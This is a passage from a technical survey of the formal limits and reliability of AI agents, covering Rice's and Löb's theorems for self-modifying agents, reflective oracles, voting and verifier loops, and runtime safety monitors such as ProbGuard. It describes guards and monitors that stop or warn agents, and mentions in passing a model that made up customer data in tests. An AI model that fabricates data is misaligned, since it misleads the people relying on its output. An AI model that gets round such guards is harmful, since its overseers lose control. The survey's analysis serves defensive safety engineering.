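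Checking whether a property holds in every finite system is undecidable. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no program can list exactly the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program T, there is a sentence that is true only in structures containing a complete record of a run in which T stops. The negation of that sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when T never stops.

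But the structures in Trakhtenbrot's theorem can be of any finite size. If a maximum size is set, there are finitely many to check, and the only remaining obstacle is the computation required. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI able to modify itself could turn into a structure of any finite size, so a developer who relies on a maximum also has to prevent the system from exceeding it.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program x into its next version Φ(x), and suppose that what Φ(x) does depends only on what x does. If Φ changes some programs from safe to unsafe but leaves the status of others unchanged, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ will change it from safe to unsafe.

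From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, which is too strong. A shop could replace the refund agent's language model every week forever, and the proof of the $100 limit would still cover every version. Here Φ never turns a safe agent into an unsafe one, because the guard stays the same. The fixed guard is a loss of generality, as Gumbau Mezquita would count it, but the agent can still change a great deal.

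### Building a system together with its proof

If checking a finished system is too hard, developers can write the system and its safety proof at the same time. Melo and colleagues describe a version that starts with a few components that have the desired property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

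Halting is the property worked out in detail. If two steps each finish, running one after the other also finishes. Combining steps may not preserve harmlessness in the same way. A step that looks up a customer's address and a step that posts text on a public website may each be harmless, but running one after the other could publish the address. So for each property, somebody still has to find components and ways of combining them that preserve it.

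The approach also excludes some safe systems. Suppose every safe agent had a proof of its safety in Lean. Then two programs run side by side could decide whether any given agent is safe. The first would go through all possible Lean proofs in order until it found one that shows the agent is safe, and the second would run the agent until it broke a rule. One of them would always succeed, which is impossible because no procedure can decide the safety of every agent. So if Lean proves only true statements, some safe agents have no safety proof in Lean. The same is true of any other proof system whose proofs a computer can check. This is a form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

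This matters little in most engineering, because a developer can choose a different design that does have a proof. It is a bigger problem when the system doing the reasoning relies on its own future proofs.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Let T now be a proof system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for the statement "T proves A". One would like T to prove □A → A for every statement A, since that would mean T knows its proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that this is too much to ask:

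If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if it can prove A. For example, if T is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. Proving that statement would amount to proving T's own consistency.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as the program D uses its own code. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Assume that T proves □A → A. Then:

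1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then A".
2. T can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves L.
3. Combining these two results, T proves A.
4. By the assumption □A → A, A is true.
5. So if T proves L, then A. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then A", which is equivalent to L.
6. T has therefore proved L, and it can verify that it has. Together with step 5, this proves A.

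Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and that it plans a successor that will follow the same rule. Before building it, the agent wants a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, it needs

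□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b. But if T proved this for every b, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So if T is reliable, the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. But each generation has a weaker proof system than the one before, which is the opposite of what one would want from a system that improves itself. After five generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these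 only partly solved the underlying problem.

The obstacle arises when a successor's safety depends on trusting proofs that nobody has seen yet. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, carries out any action that comes with a valid Lean proof. Its users have to trust that what Lean proves is true, and they need grounds for this from outside Lean. A successor behind the refund guard avoids the obstacle because its safety depends on the calculation t + a ≤ 100, and T can easily prove that a program does this calculation correctly.

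The obstacle is also specific to agents that insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

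### An agent that cannot imagine its equal

Prediction raises a similar difficulty. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed, is an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. It interacts with an environment in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given everything so far. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all computable ones:

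ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Simple environments therefore start with more weight, and those that predict the percepts well gain weight over time. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

AIXI can learn to predict any computable environment, so it can't be computable itself. Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. An environment could then run this predictor and always output the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance, so it never learns the sequence.

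As a result, the class of things AIXI can consider does not include AIXI itself. If its environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment need not be computable, so AIXI may give it no weight, and the guarantee that AIXI's predictions become accurate no longer applies. AIXI also can't properly consider the computer it runs on, because the model treats the agent as separate from the world and connected to it only by inputs and outputs. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment.

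Giving AIXI a halting oracle, which answers whether any ordinary program halts, would let it predict ordinary programs but not the second agent. That agent would have the oracle too, and the oracle doesn't answer questions about programs that use it.

### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found an oracle that does answer questions about programs that use it. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that may flip coins and call the oracle, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that stop with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1, an oracle O is reflective if it satisfies two conditions:

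- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is always 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) is always 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random with any odds. Each call is independent of the others.

The freedom in the exact case removes the contradiction in "do the opposite" programs. Let M be the program that asks the oracle whether M itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer:

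M = 1 − O(M, ½).

Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability x. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

| Value of x | Probability that M returns 1 | What the conditions require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below ½ | above ½ | x = 1 | no |
| ½ | ½ | nothing | yes |
| above ½ | below ½ | x = 0 | no |

So the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.5, and so does M. If M queried the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 instead, the only consistent probability of the oracle returning 1 would be 0.3, and M would return 1 with probability 0.7.

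Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all programs at once. Their proof uses a rule that maps each assignment of answer probabilities to the set of assignments that the conditions would then allow. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this rule, meaning an assignment that belongs to its own set. A generalized version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that games have equilibria, shows that such a fixed point exists.

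A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If each player is an ordinary program that tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

Each player can instead ask a reflective oracle which choice is better. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player should choose heads if y is above ½, and the second should choose heads if x is below ½. If y were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and y would be 0, which is a contradiction. Any other value of x or y except ½ leads to a similar contradiction. So x and y must both be ½, which is the Nash equilibrium.

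Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this works for every such game in which each player has two actions, and extended the method to more actions. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. If a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles lead to different ones. For example, two drivers who must both keep left or both keep right could settle on either side, depending on the oracle. The players must therefore share one oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) treat how to justify this assumption as an open problem.

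### Learning about equals

The original existence proof didn't show how to find a reflective oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that at least one is limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge on each of the oracle's answers, although nobody can generally tell how close the current guess is.

At stage k, the program assigns answers to the first k queries, using probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the answers don't violate the conditions. Then it tries to extend the assignment to k + 1 queries, and backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the choice at each stage eventually stops changing.

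Leike and colleagues also proved that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles, because a reflective oracle's random answers in the difficult cases provide too little information. Reflective oracles therefore don't conflict with Turing's result.

These oracles help with a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They studied players who play the same game repeatedly, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always choose what seems best. If each player initially gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the players' best responses when they believe the others' strategies come from that class.

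It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains the best response to any beliefs about opponents from that class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. One such class consists of the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t can be any round or never. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may lie outside the class.

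Leike and colleagues' class contains every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. This includes all ordinary computable strategies and, for a wide range of initial beliefs, the best responses of an agent like AIXI that averages over all environments computable with the same oracle. Such an agent can therefore consider a world that contains its equals, which AIXI can't. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers this in more detail.

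A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The second could do better by playing tails more often. But each agent starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine would lead to zero reward forever, so neither agent tries anything else and finds out that this belief is wrong.

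Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent that uses it picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. This makes it try enough different actions to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the probability that an agent could gain at least ε by switching strategy falls toward zero.

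Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, later said that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply the missing proof and extend the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. Their strategies are also limit-computable, so a computer can approximate them, but there is no general way to tell how long a good approximation will take.

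Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Leike and colleagues note that in the prisoner's dilemma with the simple class of strategies, the players may cooperate forever, or they may eventually both defect forever.

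## How likely is a pipeline to finish, and to finish correctly?

If the steps of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without error, a system could average only about one error per 1.4 million steps.

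This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that nothing repairs it. An orchestrator can raise the chance of success by querying the model several times and comparing the answers before acting, or by checking each answer and trying again if the check fails.

### Voting until one answer leads

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a voting rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. The orchestrator keeps sending the same query until one answer has k more votes than any other.

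Suppose only two answers ever appear, the correct one with probability p and one wrong answer with probability 1 − p, and the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains a wrong votes, it contains a + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(a+k) · (1 − p)^a. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this new sequence, which has probability p^a · (1 − p)^(a+k). That is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first probability, whatever a is. Every winning sequence for one answer pairs up with a winning sequence for the other in this way, so

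P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

When p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer. Over 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance of an error per step | Average votes per step | Chance that every step is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.06 | 34% |
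| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Going from 34% to 99% takes about one more call per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of 5 would give the same 99% over about 100 million steps.

The orchestrator has to hold a vote at every step for this to work. If each call made 1,000 moves at once, it would rarely get them all right, and two calls would rarely return the same moves. Blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as single moves for the same k, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

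### A million moves without a mistake

Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as an intermediate. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never be placed on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues had reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the leading reasoning models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero.

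Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that makes a separate series of model calls for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which both go into the next prompt. Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps. The rates changed little as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the researchers chose the small model GPT-4.1 mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models.

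MAKER required a lead of 3. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, the formula predicts a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of 2 and 99.9% with a lead of 3. MAKER also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, because the model's reasoning tended to become confused and repetitive.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single run cannot distinguish a 95% chance of success from a 99.9% chance, but the voting record shows that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts.

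The task suited the method well because the prompt supplied the strategy, every step was of the same kind, and the orchestrator could compare answers exactly. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can find one. They also report promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers, where the models split up the task themselves.

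*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as a large-scale example of its theory of how agents can check each other, but notes that the theory uses deterministic checks whereas MAKER relies on repeated random answers.

### How correlated are the errors?

The voting formula assumes that every step has the same error rate. If some prompts are much harder than others, the votes on a hard prompt tend to be wrong together.

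Suppose the correct answer gets only 40% of the votes on one of the million steps, and a single wrong answer gets the rest. With a required lead of 3, the correct answer wins that step 23% of the time, so the whole run succeeds at most 23% of the time. With a required lead of 4, this falls to 16%. More voting makes the result worse because it selects the most common answer more reliably, and that answer is wrong. The average error rate would not reveal the problem, since one bad step in a million hardly changes it.

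Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps in two ways. First, they ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if one error in ten tended to recur, the two runs would have a 35% chance of sharing none.

The full run was a larger test. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors but barely changed the average error rate. A few steps still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

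So the errors were somewhat correlated, but not enough to make voting fail on this task. The result may not hold for tasks where a model systematically makes the same mistake. For example, voting would probably have confirmed much of the customer data that GPT-OSS-20B made up in the tests by Sah and colleagues.

Votes are also more alike when the sampling temperature is low. MAKER drew its first vote at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. At 0.1, a 60–40 preference between two tokens becomes about 98–2, so if the preferred token leads to a wrong answer, nearly every vote repeats it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Either could help if the mistake comes from the wording or is specific to one model, but not if all the models misunderstand the task in the same way.

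### A loop between a language model and a verifier

When software can check an answer, the orchestrator can simply retry until the check succeeds. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, analyze a loop that produces formally verified programs in four stages:

1. The language model writes the code or its specification.
2. A compiler checks that the code is valid.
3. The system looks for loop invariants, which are conditions that remain true each time a loop in the program repeats.
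4. An SMT solver tries to prove that the program meets its specification.

Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ (here a number, not the transition function), independently of earlier attempts. A success moves the system to the next stage, and a failure leaves it where it is. After the fourth success, the system enters the state "verified" and stays there. This makes it an absorbing Markov chain, which means that from every state it can reach a state it never leaves.

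Let E be the average number of attempts that a stage takes. The system always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ that attempt fails and the stage starts over. So E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, which gives E = 1/δ. The four stages together take 4/δ attempts on average, or 8 if δ = ½.

The paper gives a second expression for the average, (4 − 3δ)/δ, which equals 4/δ − 3 and comes to 5 when δ = ½. The average number of failed attempts is 4/δ − 4, so this expression counts the failures plus one, as if the four successes were a single attempt. In the chain that Dantas and colleagues define, every success takes an attempt, so the average is exactly 4/δ, although the paper often calls this an upper bound.

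An operator setting a time limit needs to know how often the loop takes much longer than average. The paper claims that the probability of needing more than n attempts is at most α(1 − δ)ⁿ for a constant α, but this is wrong. The loop needs more than n attempts exactly when at most three of the first n succeed. For δ = ½ and n = 20, this has probability

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%.

The paper's formula gives an α of at most 8 here, which would make the probability less than 0.001%. No other constant works for every n either, because the number of ways to have exactly three successes grows roughly as n³. Long runs are still rare, and a limit of 20 attempts would be adequate in this case, but an operator should calculate the limit from the exact sum.

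Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed their theory. The trials simulated the same chain. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew four random waiting times and added them up, repeating this 10,000 times. The trials took about a tenth of a second of computing time in total and involved no language model, compiler or solver. The averages closely match 4/δ (for example, 8.012 attempts at δ = 0.5), which shows that the program is consistent with the algebra. The trials do not test whether real systems behave like the chain, which the paper leaves to future work.

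One doubtful assumption is that the system never has to return to an earlier stage. If the code contains a bug, no loop invariant will make the proof succeed, and the model has to rewrite the code. In the extreme case, where every failure sends the system back to the first stage, it needs four successes in a row. At δ = ½, that takes 30 attempts on average instead of 8.

### When some tasks are impossible

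The chain also uses the same δ for every task. The paper supports its range of values with published benchmark results, such as 0.543 for GPT-4 repairing vulnerable code and 0.36 for CodeLlama finding loop invariants. These figures are averages over many different tasks.

Suppose δ is 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0 for the other half, perhaps because those programs are wrong and no proof exists. The average δ is 0.45, for which the formula predicts about 9 attempts. But the first half takes 4.4 attempts on average and the second half never finishes, so the expected number of attempts over all tasks is infinite.

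The problem remains if every task is possible. With δ = 0.89 for half of the tasks and 0.01 for the rest, the average is again 0.45, but the expected number of attempts is

½ (4/0.89 + 4/0.01) ≈ 202.

This is because 1/δ rises steeply as δ approaches 0, so a few very hard tasks can dominate the average time.

A developer can detect such differences by recording what happens after a failure. If every task had δ = 0.45, a second attempt at a stage would succeed 45% of the time. In the example with impossible tasks, only about 8% of second attempts succeed, because a first failure usually means that the task is impossible. A benchmark that reports only first attempts cannot distinguish these cases. If the success rate drops like this, the developer should limit the number of attempts and hand the remaining tasks to a person.

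### Mistakes that no retry can repair

So far, a failed attempt has only wasted time. But an agent that acts on the world can make a mistake that rules out success. Suppose the refund agent owes a customer exactly $60. If it pays $50 by mistake, it can send another $10, but if it pays $70, it can't get the extra $10 back, and no further model call will help.

In *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, Wang calls this goal loss, meaning a move from a state where success is still possible to one where it isn't. In Wang's model, a task needs L successful steps in order. Each call has one of three outcomes:

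- With probability p, it completes the current step.
- With probability π, it causes goal loss.
- Otherwise nothing changes, and the agent can try again.

The "nothing changes" outcomes only delay the result. Whether a step ends in success depends on which of the other two outcomes comes first, and success comes first with probability p/(p + π). So

P(task succeeds) = (p/(p + π))^L.

The average number of calls before the task succeeds or fails for good is (1 − P)/π, where P is the probability that it succeeds. If π = 0, the average is L/p. With four steps this becomes 4/p, the result for the verifier loop.

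If p = 0.5 and π = 0.01, a 4-step task succeeds 92% of the time and a 50-step task only 37% of the time. Retries also now add risk. A weaker model with p = 0.1 and the same π makes more calls per step, each with the same risk, so it succeeds on the 4-step task 68% of the time.

The formula also applies to a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, if the orchestrator stops at the first accepted answer. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Then p = 0.1 and π = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the accepted answer is right only 69% of the time. If the model is right half the time, this rises to 95%. The loop eventually finishes in both cases, but is less likely to finish correctly on harder tasks.

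Some tasks require risky actions. Wang proved that if every route to the goal passes through at least m points where the chance of goal loss is at least q, no strategy can succeed with probability greater than (1 − q)^m. Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new database in 20 batches and deletes the old copy of each batch as it goes. If each batch has a 2% chance of not having copied properly, the agent succeeds at most 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time, however many calls it makes.

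The theorem assumes that no strategy can reduce q. In practice, an agent might compare the copied batch with the original before deleting, or vote on the deletion first, which would raise the ceiling. The theorem applies only to the risk that remains after all such checks. Keeping a backup would remove the ceiling in this example, because the agent could restore a bad batch and try again.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, any constant risk per step eventually leads to goal loss. At one chance in 10,000 per step, the agent has an even chance of keeping its goal for about 6,900 steps. Wang proved that the agent has a positive chance of never losing the goal only if the risks at all future steps have a finite sum and no single step is certain to cause the loss. A risk that shrinks toward zero can still make goal loss certain. If the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of keeping the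 goal for n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², the agent has a 50% chance of never losing the goal.

These formulas need values for p and π, which can be hard to estimate. Wang notes that an outside observer may not be able to tell whether a call made progress, did nothing or caused goal loss.

### Computing the probability of reaching a bad state

Most agents can go back, go off course or repeat steps rather than follow a fixed list of stages, so a simple formula is rarely available. Probabilistic model checking handles these cases. The developer provides a finite-state Markov chain, and the model checker calculates the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

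Consider an invented household robot. When the stove is on, it may be out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes at a time. Each minute, it does one of the following:

| Where the robot is, with the stove on | What happens next |
|---|---|
| In the kitchen | turns off the stove and finishes (50%), stays (30%), leaves (20%) |
| Away | returns to the kitchen (60%), stays away (30%), exceeds the limit (10%) |

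Let x be the probability that the robot ever exceeds the limit if it is now in the kitchen, and y the probability if it is away. Each equals the average of the probabilities one step later:

x = 0.3x + 0.2y
y = 0.6x + 0.3y + 0.1

The solution is x = 2/37 ≈ 5% and y = 7/37 ≈ 19%. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for much larger chains.

The framework of Koohestani and colleagues lets the developer leave some choices open. The Markov chain then becomes a Markov decision process, and the model checker finds the highest and lowest possible probabilities. Suppose we don't know what the robot does in the kitchen. It exceeds the limit with probability 1 if it always leaves again, but y falls to 1/7, about 14%, if it always turns off the stove.

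This example is simplified, because the chance of exceeding the limit depends on how long the robot has already been away. A more accurate model would include that time in the state.

### Learning the chain from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. The stove rule above comes from this paper, but the probabilities in that example are invented. The system describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often each combination follows another. It adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible next states, and the robot went to the same one all 10 times it left, the estimates are 11/13 for that next state and 1/13 for each of the other two.

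While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would not intervene when the invented robot is in the kitchen, where its probability of staying safe is 95%, but would intervene when the robot is away, where the probability is 81%.

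Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, this requires between 530 and 100,000 runs per task, but the experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reported results. A margin of 0.1 is also wide, since a state with a 95% estimated probability of staying safe could really be at 85%, below a threshold of 90%.

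The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts are enough to predict what the agent does next. Suppose the robot is more likely to forget the stove after several interruptions, but the state does not record interruptions. More data would then improve the chain's probability estimates without correcting this omission. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

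They tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

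Warning the agent led to half as many unsafe runs as the most lenient stopping rule, and the agent completed about as many tasks. But the agent can still act unsafely after a warning. A guard that stops the robot from leaving while the stove is on would rule out this particular hazard, if its sensors work and nobody else turns the stove on while the robot is out.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven test scenarios, in one case 38.7 seconds ahead. That warning came at a threshold of 70%, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violation.

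## Will a system that feeds on its own output settle down?

Some systems use their own output as their next input. An agent on a long job may keep rewriting its summary of the work so far, and a company may train a new language model on text that an older one wrote. Each round starts with the mistakes of earlier rounds, which may fade, level off or keep growing, depending on the system. Control engineers developed methods for telling these cases apart in machines such as autopilots, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models.

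### When errors shrink

Let F stand for one round, so that a system in state x moves to F(x). A fixed point is a state x* that the round leaves unchanged, so F(x*) = x*. F is a contraction if it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor:

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ α · distance(x, y), where α is less than 1.

Halving a number and adding 3 is a contraction with α = ½. Its fixed point is 6, and repeating it from 10 gives 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. If the set of states has no gaps, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from any starting state converges to that point.

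A language model may add a new error in each round. Let eₜ be the distance from the fixed point after t rounds. If each round shrinks this distance by a factor α and then adds at most ε, we have

eₜ₊₁ ≤ α·eₜ + ε.

Applying this t times gives

eₜ ≤ αᵗ·e₀ + ε(1 + α + α² + … + αᵗ⁻¹).

The first term shrinks toward zero, and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − α), so the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − α). With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.25 when α = 0.8. When α = 0.99, it is 5, a hundred times the error of a single round. At α = 1 there is no long-run bound, because errors of 0.05 per round can keep adding up.

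### Lyapunov functions and disturbances

Many stable systems are not contractions, or are hard to recognize as such. A more general method uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state. This number is 0 at the fixed point and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step:

V(F(x)) < V(x) whenever x is not the fixed point.

V works like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It resembles the refund agent's counter k, but it need not be a whole number, so it could keep falling without getting close to 0. This can't happen if F and V are continuous and the system stays in a bounded region.

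An invented balancing device has an error x that grows by 20% at each step unless a motor corrects it. The controller tries to subtract half the error, but the motor can change x by at most 1 per step. For x between −2 and 2, the next error is 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x. For x above 2, it is 1.2x − 1, and negative errors mirror this. With V(x) = |x|, V falls at every step when 0 < |x| < 5. An error of 5 stays at 5, while an error of 6 grows to 6.2 and keeps growing. The states with |x| < 5, from which the error returns to 0, are the region of attraction.

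Real devices also face disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A system is input-to-state stable if

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the size of the largest disturbance. The term β fades to 0 over time. The term γ is 0 when there are no disturbances and increases with their size. So the starting point eventually stops mattering, and small disturbances have only small lasting effects. The bound for contractions is an example, with β = αᵗ·e₀ and γ = ε/(1 − α).

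### A contraction that nobody measured

*AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. Logs arrive faster than the agents can read them, so GPT-4 compresses overlapping windows of the text into summaries. According to one of the paper's theorems, repeated compression keeps the summary within ε/(1 − α) of a stable one.

The proof is the calculation above, but the theorem assumes that a stable summary exists and that compression contracts toward it, which are the difficult parts. Bai and colleagues never measured α or ε. They assume that windows overlapping by more than 50% make α less than 1, but their system uses an overlap of exactly 50%.

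Even if the compressor really were a contraction, its summaries could still be bad. A compressor that turned every log into "no problems found" would satisfy the assumption with α = 0 and ε = 0. A separate theorem covers how much useful information survives, but it also assumes a limit on how much is lost.

The system resolved 94.2% of simulated incidents, compared with 88.5% without the compressor, and the summaries kept 92.8% of the critical information. Bai and colleagues don't report how that share changes as the system compresses its own summaries. If every round lost 7.2% of what remained, 22% would be left after 20 rounds.

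One could estimate α by starting the loop from two different summaries, feeding both the same new logs, and checking whether the summaries become more alike. But a proof has to cover all pairs of summaries, not just the ones tried. That is difficult for text, because adding the word "not" can change everything that follows.

### Rewriting the same sentence

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops for 50 rounds each with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open-weight model, at temperature 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model made the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, it summarized the sentence and then negated its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny measured similarity in meaning on a scale adjusted to match human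 judgments, where 1 is the maximum:

| Loop | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.82 to 0.95 | settles near 0.75 |
| Negation | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | mostly below 0.2 |

The rewritten sentences formed two clusters at a medium level of detail, one up to round 18 and the other from round 21 to the end. The negated sentences formed no cluster at any level of detail. So the prompt can determine whether a loop stays in one area of meaning.

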